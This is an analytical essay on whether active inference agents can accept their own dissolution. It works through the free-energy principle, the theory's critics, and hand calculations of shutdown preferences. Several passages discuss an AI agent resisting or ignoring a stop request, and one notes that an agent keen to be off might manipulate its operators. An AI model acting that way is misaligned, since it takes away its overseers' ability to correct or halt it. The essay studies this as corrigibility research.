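# Whether an active inference agent can accept its own dissolution

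## What self-evidencing is, and what accepting dissolution could mean

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of things that stay distinct from their surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the 2000s, and its advocates now apply it to bounded, self-organising systems of every size. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) lists organelles, cells, organisms and societies as examples. Active inference is the account of perception, action and planning that Friston and others built on the principle. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) offers an informal gloss on both, that anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its own existence.

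In active inference, an agent is described as "seeking evidence for its own existence". This seems to conflict with the behavior of a few ant species, in which a worker that meets an intruder bursts its own body, killing itself and helping to save the nest. Either the ant is a counterexample, or the phrase means something other than trying to stay alive. Engineers who want to build active inference machines that they can still switch off face a similar puzzle. Several of the theory's key terms are ordinary words with technical meanings, and much of the puzzle depends on which meaning is intended.

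### Models, surprise and free energy

A generative model is a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce observations. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) distinguishes it from the generative process, the physical events that produce the observations. For example, an animal in a burrow might have a generative model that links cold air to a hole in the wall. The generative process is the actual wall and air.

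Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an observation. Suppose the animal's model assigns probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Using natural logarithms, which give surprise in nats, the surprise is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for feeling warm and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats for feeling cold. Surprise in this sense is not a feeling. It doesn't track harm either, since warmth would be the more surprising observation under a model that assigned 0.9 to cold.

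Working out surprise exactly means summing over every hidden cause that could lie behind an observation, which is hopeless for a large model. Variational free energy is a computable quantity that never falls below surprise:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)] = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)]$$

Here *o* is the observation, *s* the hidden cause and *q* the agent's current belief about that cause. The agent can evaluate the middle expression from its own belief and model. The result bounds surprise because the last term on the right-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. This term measures how far the belief lies from the exact Bayesian answer.

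In the burrow example, suppose the model gives a hole a prior probability of 0.1, and cold air follows 55% of the time if there is a hole and 5% of the time if there isn't. Cold then has an overall probability of 0.1, as before. The animal feels cold but still gives a hole a probability of only 0.1, when the exact posterior is 0.55. This mismatch adds 0.453 nats to free energy, bringing it to 2.756. Revising the belief to 0.55 lowers free energy to 2.303, the lowest that revising the belief can achieve. To lower it further, the animal has to change what it feels by plugging the hole and getting warm. Once its belief catches up, free energy drops to 0.105.

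*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) calls the first route perception and the second action. It describes a Markov blanket as the set of states that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. Once the blanket's states are known, the outside carries no further information about the inside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. If a cell's blanket deteriorates, Kirchhoff and colleagues write, there will be no evidence for the cell's existence and it will cease to exist. Dissolution is the loss of this boundary that makes a system a separate thing, which for an organism means death.

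The definitions are very broad. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that they cover a pair of coupled pendulums, and so distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Only an adaptive system can modulate its own coupling to its environment. A system can therefore minimise free energy, in the sense the principle requires, without wanting anything.

### Evidence for oneself

In *The self-evidencing brain*, first published in 2014, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy takes the notion of self-evidencing from Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation. For Hempel, an explanation is self-evidencing when the fact it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. Hohwy's example is a footprint in the snow. A burglar would explain the footprint, and the footprint is the reason to believe in the burglar. This circle is harmless, and becomes vicious only if somebody doubts the footprint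 itself, for example by suggesting that hoaxers made it, because belief in the burglar can't then be used to support the footprint. Hohwy concludes that the circle creates an "evidentiary boundary" with evidence and hypothesis inside it and hidden causes outside, which can only be inferred.

Hohwy then puts the brain in the footprint-reader's position, as a model that generates hypotheses about what causes its sensory input. Whenever a hypothesis accounts for the input, the input becomes evidence for the model. Statisticians call the probability of the data under a model "model evidence". Surprise is its negative logarithm, so lowering surprise is the same as raising model evidence. When the animal plugs its burrow, the model evidence from what it feels rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

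Evidence for a model is evidence for an agent's existence only if we identify the agent with the model. Hohwy identifies them on the ground that the model or agent would not exist unless the input it explains occurred. Kirchhoff and colleagues identify the whole body with a model. They hold that an organism is itself a model of its world, rather than merely having one, much as a fish's build reflects the fluid dynamics of water. Friston, in a formulation Hohwy quotes, explicitly states the identification as a condition: "if we regard the agent as a model of its world".

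The bursting ant looks paradoxical mainly because of this identification, which is open to some doubt. Model evidence measures how well observations fit a model, not how long the thing embodying the model will last. Fit and survival go together only if the model gives high probability to the observations that a surviving agent would make, as it presumably does for most organisms most of the time.

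In *The self-evidencing agent*, the introduction to a book in preparation, Hohwy also separates the "self" in "self-evidencing" from the self of ordinary speech. The word refers first to the circular process in which a model explains an observation that then supports the model. What people call the self is only the part of that model that represents internal causes of the agent's observations. Hohwy asks whether self-evidencing is inherently egotistical and answers that value and ethics cannot arise from it, although it has a place for them. If that is right, we can't tell from the term alone whether a self-evidencing agent will give up its life.

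### The principle and the models people build with it

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that things exist and ask what those things must do, whereas biological theories commonly ask what things must do to exist. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw of a ball but doesn't tell anyone how to throw one. They hold that the principle cannot be falsified because it is mathematics, although a specific generative model of a specific creature can be.

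Hohwy takes the same view of self-evidencing, and concludes that it makes no sense to say some organisms evolved it and others did not, because it describes whatever persists. Friston and colleagues treat a "thing" as something whose statistical pattern holds steady over some stretch of time, so persistence is relative to a timescale. It is disputed whether such a description also amounts to an imperative to go on existing. The publisher's summary of Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025), a book-length critique, presents the free energy principle as a formal version of the drive for self-preservation.

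In an active inference model, by contrast, the modeller chooses the agent's prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent expects and therefore seeks. The agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, a score that rewards both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) note in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that these preferences can be read as exponentiated rewards, with the preference for an outcome proportional to exp(reward). For instance, rewards of 2.197 for warmth and 0 for cold give the burrow example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

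In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue that choosing the preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and that goal-directed behaviour does not emerge from free-energy minimisation alone. In a small experiment, they trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, using ten agents for each of four ways of writing the preferences, over 200 episodes. Agents whose preferences specified a single square for each step all reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. When the preferences specified only the final square, the agents learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. All the agents used the same free-energy machinery, and they were drawn to the corner because the experimenters had assigned probability to it in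 the preferences.

Engineers routinely use this freedom. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025), which concerns computational counterparts of physical assets, expresses goals as a table of probabilities over future observations. The format of such a table allows a designer to add a row for "switched off".

That does not quite settle whether an active inference agent can accept its end, because prior preferences also have a biological reading. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes them as modelling the states a self-regulating system must stay within to persist. On that reading, nature has already set the preferences, and survival dominates them. Kiefer grants that in computational models the preferences work much like an ad hoc reward function, but adds that a separately specified preference distribution "is not a deep feature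 of active inference". In one alternative formulation, the preferences come from the same model the agent uses for prediction, averaged over actions. A designer using that formulation presumably could not just add a preference for being off, because being off would have to be a normal part of the agent's world.

### Permission, preference and non-resistance

"Accepting dissolution" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

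*Permission* is a property of the theory. The free-energy principle permits self-ending if it can describe, without contradiction, a system whose own activity ends its boundary. One coherent case is enough to show this, and it need not involve an agent with goals; a flame that uses up its fuel might qualify.

A particular agent has a *preference* for dissolution if, in some circumstances, it ranks a plan that ends in its own dissolution above one in which it continues. In an active inference model, anyone can check this from the numbers. The ending might itself have a high prior preference, or it might be a consequence the agent accepts to secure something else, such as a safe nest. An agent that prefers the ending for its own sake will look for ways to bring it about, while one that defends a nest has no reason to die when the nest is not under threat. Because an agent observes nothing after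 it has gone, its preference has to attach to something its model represents beforehand, perhaps a state labelled "off" or a nest whose rescue it can predict but will never see. If the modeller leaves out all such states, the question of whether the agent would rather end has no answer in that model.

*Non-resistance* means that the agent does not try to stop something else from ending it. The notion is interesting only for an agent that can foresee its end and has some means of preventing it, since even a stone doesn't resist being crushed. Designers of machines usually want a stricter property. A shutdownable agent stops when asked and does not act to prevent, hasten or manipulate the request. The definition includes hastening because a machine with a strong preference for being off would never resist shutdown, but it might misbehave to make its operators press the button.

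A soldier who volunteers for a mission that will probably kill her has the preference, but she may still fight hard against anyone who tries to kill her. A thermostat doesn't resist being unplugged, but it has no preferences. The bursting ant is evidence that the principle permits dissolution, provided the principle describes ants at all. Whether the ant also has the preference depends on which model a biologist fits to it. Because nobody asked the ant to stop, its death is poor evidence about whether an agent would let others switch it off.

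### Shutdown and death

Switching off a computer does much less to the program than killing does to an animal. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, call ordinary software "immortal" because people can copy it to other hardware and run it again. In "mortal" computation, a term that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) traces to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the learned parameters are useful only to the hardware that learned them. When that hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, as an animal's is when it dies.

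A present-day neural network is immortal in this sense because its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are stored in files. Operators can halt the network, save its working memory and resume it later with almost nothing lost. They can stop one copy while others keep running. They can end a session without saving, which destroys whatever that copy had learned since it started. They can also delete every copy of the weights, and only this comes close to death. When an animal dies, the process, the body and the only copy of what it has learned all end together. To ask whether an agent would accept shutdown, we therefore have to specify what will stop and what will remain.

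The contrast may not hold for every machine, because it depends on how a machine stores what it knows. Ororbia and Friston want engineers to build mortal computers, partly to save energy. They report that moving data between memory and processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. Cutting the power to such a device could truly dissolve it if its knowledge existed only in a physical state that the power maintained. Organisms are always in that position. According to MIT's 2026 notice of an interview about the book, Nave argues that living things are inherently unstable and that theories of stability-seeking control are therefore inadequate to explain them. Unlike a chip, which can sit unused for a year, a cell that stops its repairs and metabolism soon loses the boundary it would need to restart.

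A machine with a backup can still have a reason to resist shutdown. The agent plans with its generative model, so a restart affects its plans only if the model includes one within the period the agent plans over. If the model represents "off" as a state with no exit, it doesn't distinguish a pause from a deletion. Even an agent that correctly expects to wake up loses the time it spends off, and if its preferences concern work it could have done in those hours, a harmless, fully reversible shutdown still leaves those preferences less satisfied.

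## Whether the free-energy principle rules out self-termination

An agent's preferences about its own end would hardly matter if the free-energy principle made self-termination impossible for everything that exists. The case that the principle does so rests on a transcendental argument, which starts from an accepted fact, here that organisms exist, and works back to what must be true for that fact to be possible.

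### From existing to minimising surprise

The argument comes in several versions. The one that van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, lay out runs roughly as follows:

1. Things tend towards disorder. An organism holds this tendency off for as long as it stays alive.
2. It can do so only under certain conditions. Of all the states its body could be in, there is a limited region in which it stays intact, and while it lives it keeps returning to that region.
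3. Anyone who comes across a living organism should therefore expect to find it inside the region. States inside have a high probability and states outside have a low one, so staying inside amounts to keeping surprise low.
4. Because free energy is an upper bound on surprise, we can describe an organism that stays intact as minimising free energy.

Much of this is true by definition. A living organism stays within the region in which it remains intact because, as van Es and Kirchhoff point out, we defined the region that way.

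The argument also requires no effort from the thing that survives. In Van Es and Kirchhoff's example of an egg-and-spoon race, the egg is the system, the spoon is its sensory states and the runner is its environment. While the egg stays in the spoon, the influences on it stay within narrow bounds, which is what low surprise means for an egg. The runner's effort keeps the egg whole without the egg doing anything.

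### The step that does not follow

The argument shows only that if a thing persists over some period, we can describe it as minimising free energy over that period. To rule out self-termination, it would also have to show that everything strives to persist, which doesn't follow. Similarly, everyone who finishes a marathon has run the last mile, but some runners start without trying to finish, such as pacemakers, who set the speed for others and then drop out as planned.

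The principle also applies to a system only for as long as the system persists. If an animal lives until Tuesday and then brings about its own death, the principle applies to it until Tuesday but implies nothing about whether it will be alive on Wednesday.

Some statements of the principle sound stricter but still don't rule out self-termination. According to *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025), minimising free energy is a "physical necessity for any system that persists over time", and systems that fail to do it lose their structure and dissolve. The claim about dissolution is the contrapositive of the claim about persistence, so it adds no further restriction. If this is right, an agent that ends itself must at some point have stopped minimising free energy, but that is no reason to think it couldn't do so.

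A ban on self-termination would follow more easily from the converse claim, that whatever minimises free energy persists. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) contains a result roughly like this about a "particle", its term for a thing with a Markov blanket. If the particle's activity leads it to a state that minimises expected free energy, it is certain to converge to a steady state.

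If the slogan that everything minimises free energy covers all times, then together with this claim it implies that everything lasts for ever. Things do end, so we have to weaken one of the two claims. Hohwy in effect weakens the slogan, because he holds that the principle may or may not apply to a given system under a given description. If he is right, the principle should also be able to apply to a system for a while and then stop applying. An agent that ends itself could be such a system.

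The 2019 result also presupposes that there is a steady state for the particle to converge to. For mortal creatures, that is a problem.

### The steady-state formulation and mortality

A system at steady state can keep changing. We could record every measurable feature of an animal's body at random moments and plot each recording as a point in an abstract space. If the pattern of points stays the same however long we go on, the animal is at steady state, even though the individual recordings differ. The steady state is a nonequilibrium one if the animal needs a continual flow of energy and matter to maintain it. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics* (2020) uses this pattern, a probability density over states, to describe a creature's phenotype, the characteristics that make it the kind of creature it is.

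We can describe the same animal by the way its states flow. The Fokker–Planck equation, from statistical physics, gives the rate at which a probability density changes when we know the flow and the strength of the random fluctuations that disturb it. At steady state this rate is zero, which allows us to write the flow in terms of the density. In its simplest form the result is

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

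Here *f(x)* describes how fast and in what direction the state *x* tends to change, and ℑ*(x)* is the surprise of that state. The term with Γ, which reflects the strength of the fluctuations, moves the system towards less surprising states. The term with *Q* moves it through equally surprising states, as in a repeating cycle.

The downhill flow is the reason for describing a system as seeking evidence for its own existence. This apparent drive to persist comes from an assumption. In their 2020 paper, Friston and colleagues explain that they stipulate a steady state. Given that assumption, a system must tend towards its probable states, because a "probable" state is just one in which it spends much of its time.

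Mortal animals don't satisfy the assumption. Suppose the burrowing animal has a 0.1% chance of dying each day. While alive, it feels warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. After ten years, its chance of still being alive is only 2.6%. If we calculate surprise from the probabilities at that point, being dead has a surprise of 0.026 nats, while being alive and warm has a surprise of 3.757 nats. As more years pass, the surprise of being dead shrinks towards zero and the surprise of being warm grows without limit, because death is the animal's only permanent steady state.

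The surprise of warmth returns to 0.105 nats only if we calculate it on the condition that the animal is alive. Modellers can legitimately do this, and normally want to. But they can't then cite the result as evidence that the animal avoids death, because the condition already excludes death.

Advocates of the principle know that organisms die. Van Es and Kirchhoff note that, strictly speaking, biological systems are not in steady states. They treat the term as an approximation that holds over a specified period, such as the 24 hours of a daily rhythm, and add that any resistance to disorder is temporary. Ororbia and Friston similarly describe things that remain distinct "over some macroscopic time-scale". This qualification is sensible, but it means that the principle no longer rules out self-termination. A modeller can treat an animal as being at steady state for a day on which it survives.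 If the animal dies the next day, the model of the first day is still just as accurate, whether a predator or the animal's own behaviour caused the death.

### Describing paths instead of states

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops the steady state altogether. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, or paths, whereas earlier versions of the theory assigned them to states. It opens with a conditional question: if something exists, in that it has characteristic states or dynamics, what properties must it have? Including dynamics is important because it admits things that have a typical way of changing but no typical condition to which they return.

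They begin with a general equation of motion:

$$\dot{x}(\tau) = f(x) + \omega(\tau), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le T$$

The state follows its flow *f* and random fluctuations ω disturb it, over a window of length *T*. About the flow, Friston and colleagues assume only that it doesn't change during the window. The surprise of a path then measures how far the fluctuations pushed the system away from its flow. For a single variable with a constant flow, the surprise builds up at a rate of

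$$\frac{(\dot{x} - f)^2}{4\Gamma}$$

above that of the most likely path, which simply follows the flow. The variance of the fluctuations is 2Γ.

For example, suppose a candle burns down at 2 centimetres an hour and Γ is 0.1 square centimetres per hour. Shrinking at that rate adds no extra surprise. For the lit candle to stay the same height, the fluctuations would have to cancel out the burning, which would add 2²/0.4 = 10 nats of surprise every hour. Friston and colleagues suggest that we can read the most likely paths as the "preferred trajectories that characterise a system", and in that sense burning down is the candle's preferred trajectory.

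A guided missile is a more purposeful case. MIT, in its notice of the interview with Nave, mentions missiles alongside animals as systems whose behaviour the cybernetic tradition explains by feedback control. A missile corrects for gusts of wind to stay on a course that ends in its own destruction, so a system can be very good at keeping to its characteristic path and still not last long.

The path formulation therefore removes an obstacle, since it no longer requires a mortal creature to have a permanent steady state, but it has limits. Friston and colleagues define a particle by its Markov blanket. When an organism's boundary fails, the blanket no longer exists and the definition no longer applies. The mathematics can therefore describe a path up to a thing's dissolution but not through it. The window also has to be short enough for the flow to stay the same throughout, so one window may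 not cover a whole life.

An agent that ended itself deliberately would have to anticipate where its actions lead, not just follow a path to its end. The nearest thing to such an agent in the 2022 paper is what Friston and colleagues call a strange particle, whose actions don't directly influence its internal states. Those states can infer the actions only from what the particle senses. A strange particle looks as if it plans, choosing actions that lower an expected cost and bring in information.

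The quantity to be minimised is the surprise of a sensory path, given the kind of paths that characterise that particle. This definition does not by itself make paths that end early surprising. If things of some kind typically stop in certain circumstances, the sensations that lead up to stopping have low surprise for them.

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains what goes on inside a thing or only describes it. They reply that nobody can observe a thing's internal states, which are hidden behind its blanket. We can say only that the thing behaves as if it were making inferences. This supports a descriptive reading of the principle, as a way to model whatever persists rather than an instruction to keep persisting.

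### The imperative reading

Some of what advocates have written does not fit the descriptive reading. For example, *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) quotes Friston's "one simple imperative" of 2012: "avoid surprises and you will last longer". MIT Press's description of Nave's *A Drive to Survive* attributes a similar imperative to the principle, that a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity over time if it is to survive.

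As advice, both statements give a reason to act only to those who want to last longer. Even for them, the advice isn't always good. An animal whose model made feeling cold more likely than feeling warm could avoid surprise by staying cold, and it might freeze to death.

Evolution gives the imperative some support. Organisms alive today descend from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so we should expect most of them to have preferences that keep them alive most of the time. If an organism has such preferences, avoiding surprise will tend to prolong its life.

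This seems right, and it explains why the idea of a drive to persist is so natural. But it is a generalisation about evolved creatures, and it allows exceptions, of which human daredevils may be one. It also depends on natural selection, whereas the free-energy principle applies even to things that didn't evolve, such as a pendulum. And the generalisation gives no reason to expect a drive to persist in a machine whose preferences somebody wrote.

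Hohwy proposes a different connection between existing and what an agent ought to do. For Hohwy, self-evidencing reconciles descriptive and normative views of what happens in a mind. When a machine is trained on examples that people have labelled, its mistakes are departures from the labels. An animal's sensations have no labels, so to learn from its mistakes it needs a standard that it can apply by itself. Hohwy argues that free energy is such a standard, because the agent can evaluate it without outside help and use it to judge changes to its model. He calls such an agent self-supervised, and he thinks that approaches which don't conform to self-evidencing can't explain how an agent supervises itself.

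The standard applies to inference. If the burrowing animal feels cold air and doesn't raise its estimate of the probability that there is a hole in the wall, it has made a mistake, and its free energy is higher as a result. This is a mistake even if the animal doesn't have survival as a goal.

On this view, an agent is subject to norms because it exists as a self-evidencing system, but we would need a separate argument to show that it ought to remain subject to them. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are illegal during a game, but a player can resign without breaking any of them.

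### Whether stability is a concern to go on

On the descriptive reading, if the principle describes anything that holds together for a while, then it also describes pebbles, and perhaps it misses whatever is special about living things. Van Es and Kirchhoff call this the pebble challenge. They cite Colombo and Wright (2018) among those who think the principle can't capture what is distinctive about how life is organised.

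In an early response to the problem, Friston and Stephan argued in 2007 that a plant is an open system far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff see some merit in this, but observe that stones are open systems too, since they release heat into their surroundings, for instance.

Van Es and Kirchhoff also cite Colombo and Wright's criticism of treating a bounded region of states as an organism's phenotype. Drawing such a region requires a list of all the states the organism could be in, and Nave denies that there could be such a list. She argues that organisms depend on changes in their abilities that nobody could state in advance, so no fixed set of equations can determine their possible trajectories. In *What Drives the Brain*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) take the related view that a living system's disorganisation enables it to reorganise in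 unpredictable ways.

If these critics are right, the transcendental argument has a problem even before we apply it to self-termination. For example, whether death counts as improbable depends on which records we use to define the probabilities, and an animal's biology doesn't determine which to use. Death has a frequency of zero in a record of one animal's living states, but the records of a whole species include one death for every completed life.

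Nave's main objection is about what makes a thing concerned with its own survival. Her thesis opens with the centre that runs Britain's electricity network. The centre holds the voltage at 400 kilovolts across five thousand miles of power lines, forecasts demand and brings in reserves before they are needed. In a weak sense, it also depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity. Nave compares this to the water cycle, whose processes also depend on one another, though few people now think it has purposes.

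The control centre's transistors and wires survive a power cut, whereas a bacterium's enzymes and membrane last only because its metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them.

Nave concludes that an organism takes an active part in its own continuation and a stabilising mechanism doesn't. Surprise minimisation doesn't distinguish the two, because people and pendulums both have the kind of stability it measures. This objection also undermines the supposed ban on self-termination. The ban depends on everything striving to persist, and the free-energy principle can't establish that because it doesn't distinguish striving from a pendulum's return to the vertical.

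Van Es and Kirchhoff accept that there is a problem and try to solve it within the theory. They borrow an idea of autonomy from enactivism, a school of thought that explains minds by the way living bodies keep themselves going. An autonomous system has precarious operational closure. It is operationally closed because each of its processes depends on other processes and helps to sustain others, and precarious because the processes would run down without this mutual support. A cell is autonomous in this sense, unlike a pebble. Van Es and Kirchhoff outline how the mathematics of the free-energy principle could represent such an organisation, which would allow the theory to distinguish organisms from pebbles.

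Nave thinks precarious closure is still not enough, because it leaves out how an organism's physical structure and activity depend on each other. She prefers an account by Montévil, Moreno and Mossio based on constraints, which are structures, such as a membrane, that channel the flow of energy through the organism. An organism seeks out energy and uses it to rebuild the constraints it is made of. According to Nave, only such a system has its own existence as the goal of its operations.

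On both accounts, the concern to continue existing comes from a special form of organisation that only some things have, not from the general principle, which also applies to the pebble. Even when a precarious system must act to survive, this does not guarantee that it always will. For example, a cell that has to keep repairing itself to stay alive might still stop doing so.

### What each reading implies for an agent that ends itself

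Some ants burst when they meet an intruder. In the steady-state formulation, a modeller can describe such an ant as minimising free energy over any part of its life in which its states keep to a stable pattern. The burst comes after the last such part, so the model neither predicts it nor rules it out.

A description in terms of paths can include more of what happens. If workers of the species typically approach an intruder and burst, then approaching is part of the characteristic path, and a worker that runs away is the surprising one. The description has to stop when the ant's body wall gives way. If these ants typically fled, the same mathematics would fit them equally well, with the probabilities reversed. So being able to describe a self-ending ant this way shows that the principle permits such ants, but it does not help us predict which animals will behave like them.

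On the imperative reading, the ant has done something wrong, because it could have lasted longer by avoiding the intruder. An advocate of this reading might reply that the imperative applies to the colony, which would mean treating each ant as a thing with a Markov blanket inside a larger thing that has its own. Without a reply of this kind, every agent that ends itself counts as defective, and so does a machine that willingly lets its operators turn it off.

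By Hohwy's norms, an ant that bursts in response to an intruder makes no error of inference if its model correctly represents the intruder and the effect of bursting. It would make such an error if it burst when a nestmate approached.

On Nave's view, the free-energy principle doesn't forbid self-termination, because it never captured a striving to persist. But if an organism's own existence is the goal of its operations, the ant's last operation defeats that goal, and Nave has to explain why the ant performs it. Ordinary machines don't raise this problem. The electricity control centre isn't working to preserve its own structure, so an engineer turning it off would have no such drive to overcome. If the centre could plan, it might still resist being turned off so that it could keep meeting its 400-kilovolt target.

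An agent with precarious autonomy lasts only while it maintains itself, unlike a pebble, which lasts until something breaks it. The agent can therefore bring about its own dissolution by stopping this maintenance, without actively destroying itself. A machine built from parts that needed the same constant upkeep could accept its end by doing nothing.

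## A worked calculation for an agent that can be switched off

An ordinary machine doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself, so it won't end just by neglecting its upkeep. Whether it stops when its operators ask depends on how it ranks stopping against its other plans. An active inference agent ranks plans by their expected free energy, which we can calculate by hand if the agent is small enough.

### How an agent scores its plans

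A plan, which the literature calls a policy, is a sequence of future actions. For each plan the agent predicts which states of the world would follow and what it would observe in them. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write the expected free energy *G* of a plan π as

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(s|\pi)\,\|\,p^*(s)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[p(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

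Here *q(s|π)* is the agent's prediction of the states the plan leads to, and *p\** is its prior preferences. Risk is the divergence between the two, so it is zero when the agent predicts exactly the mix of states it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the observations the agent would make in the predicted states, so it is high for a plan that takes the agent into fog.

The other common form is

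$$G(\pi) \approx \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}[\ln p^*(o)]}_{\text{negative expected utility}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The logarithm of the preference for an outcome serves as that outcome's utility. Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs. The two forms are equal if risk compares predicted and preferred observations. Da Costa and colleagues show that the second form is a lower bound on the first if risk compares hidden states, as in the first formula. The two forms are then equal when the agent can observe its state exactly.

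A T-shaped maze illustrates the value of information. One arm pays $1000 a step, the other costs $1000 a step, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. The active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects $1000 for certain. An agent that maximises only expected reward has no reason to prefer the cue, because at the start every location has an expected payoff of zero.

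To turn scores into plan probabilities, the agent applies a softmax function:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-d\,G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-d\,G(\pi')}}$$

The inverse temperature, *d*, controls how strongly the agent favours low scores. When *d* is 1, the odds of choosing the lower-scoring of two plans over the other are *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so a plan that scores one nat lower is 2.718 times as probable. Da Costa and colleagues derive this link between score and probability by assuming that, for large-scale agents, a sufficiently detailed description of the environment fixes what the agent does. Under that assumption, the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative logarithm of its probability.

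### Three steps, working or off

This example uses made-up numbers for a machine that plans three steps ahead. At each step it is either working or off, and once off it stays off for the remaining steps. Its prior preferences are 0.9 for working and 0.1 for off. Its model predicts the outcome of each plan with certainty, so ambiguity and information gain are both zero, and the expected free energy of a step is the surprise of its outcome under the preferences. This is 0.105 nats for working and 2.303 nats for off.

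The agent's penalty is 0.316 nats for staying on for all three steps and 6.908 nats for stopping at once. The difference is 6.592 nats, and the odds are 729 to 1 against stopping. A request to stop would change nothing, because the agent's preferences don't refer to requests.

Now suppose that the designers make the preferences reverse when a stop request arrives, to 0.9 for off and 0.1 for working. Complying at once then has an expected free energy of 0.316 nats, and carrying on has 6.908, so the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of complying. At least in a model, then, an active inference agent can prefer its own shutdown, using the same formula as before.

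The figure of 729 compares complying at once with never complying, so it overstates how promptly the agent stops. The agent could also work for one more step and then stop. That plan has an expected free energy of 2.513 nats and is only one-ninth as probable as stopping immediately. If the agent picks plans at random in proportion to their probabilities, it stops at once 89% of the time and delays by one step 10% of the time. If it always picks the most probable plan, it stops at once.

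The odds also depend on the inverse temperature and the planning horizon, neither of which is related to shutdown. An inverse temperature of 0.5 lowers the odds from 729 to 27, and a value of 2 raises them to 531,441. Each extra step in the planning horizon multiplies the odds by nine. The generative model sets the horizon, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, so the designer has to choose the horizon as well.

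### Writing the preferences

The result here depends mostly on the preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, which somebody has to choose. Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft ones, which spread it out more. They also distinguish fixed preferences from ones that change from step to step, which they call goal shaping.

In these terms the example's preferences are fairly soft. Hardening them to 0.999 and 0.001 raises the odds from 729 to one to almost a billion to one. Goal shaping would let a designer schedule a shutdown by making the agent prefer "working" at the first two steps and "off" at the third. Nobody knows in advance when a stop request will come, so preferences that handle one have to depend on what the agent observes.

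Torresan and colleagues' grid experiment shows how much these choices matter. The agents started without knowing what their actions did, and only six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. Agents with a hard goal for each step soon settled on one of the six. Those with a soft goal for each step took longer, and some still failed in several later episodes. Without step-by-step goals, hardness made little difference. Agents with soft goals were on the final square 15% of the time and agents with hard goals 14.2%, a difference too small to mean much with so few agents.

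But the agents without step-by-step goals learned more about the grid and found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked. The same trade-off could arise with shutdown. An agent with a precise schedule for stopping might follow it reliably but learn little about what else it could do, which would matter if the usual way of stopping failed.

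### If nothing counts after the end

In the example, every step the agent spends off adds to a plan's score. A programmer might instead end the calculation when the agent stops, reasoning that nothing happens to it afterwards. Stopping at once then scores 0 nats, while staying on still scores 0.316. The odds are 1.37 to 1 in favour of stopping, although nobody has asked the agent to stop and it has a preference of 0.9 for working. An agent that always takes the lowest-scoring plan would stop every time.

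This happens because a probability is never greater than 1, so its negative logarithm is never less than 0. Each step of working adds a little to the total, and the agent can avoid adding more only by having no more steps. The result also depends on how the designer labels the outcomes. Suppose we split "working" into ten tasks with a preference of 0.09 each. An agent that does the same task for three steps now accumulates 7.224 nats, and the odds in favour of stopping rise to 1,372 to 1.

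Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence in AIXI, a very different kind of agent. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of its death, after which it neither observes nor acts. They prove that, for such an agent, dying in this way has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero.

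If an agent knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which plan is best. Here it can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, because it lowers the value of staying alive while the value of death stays at zero.

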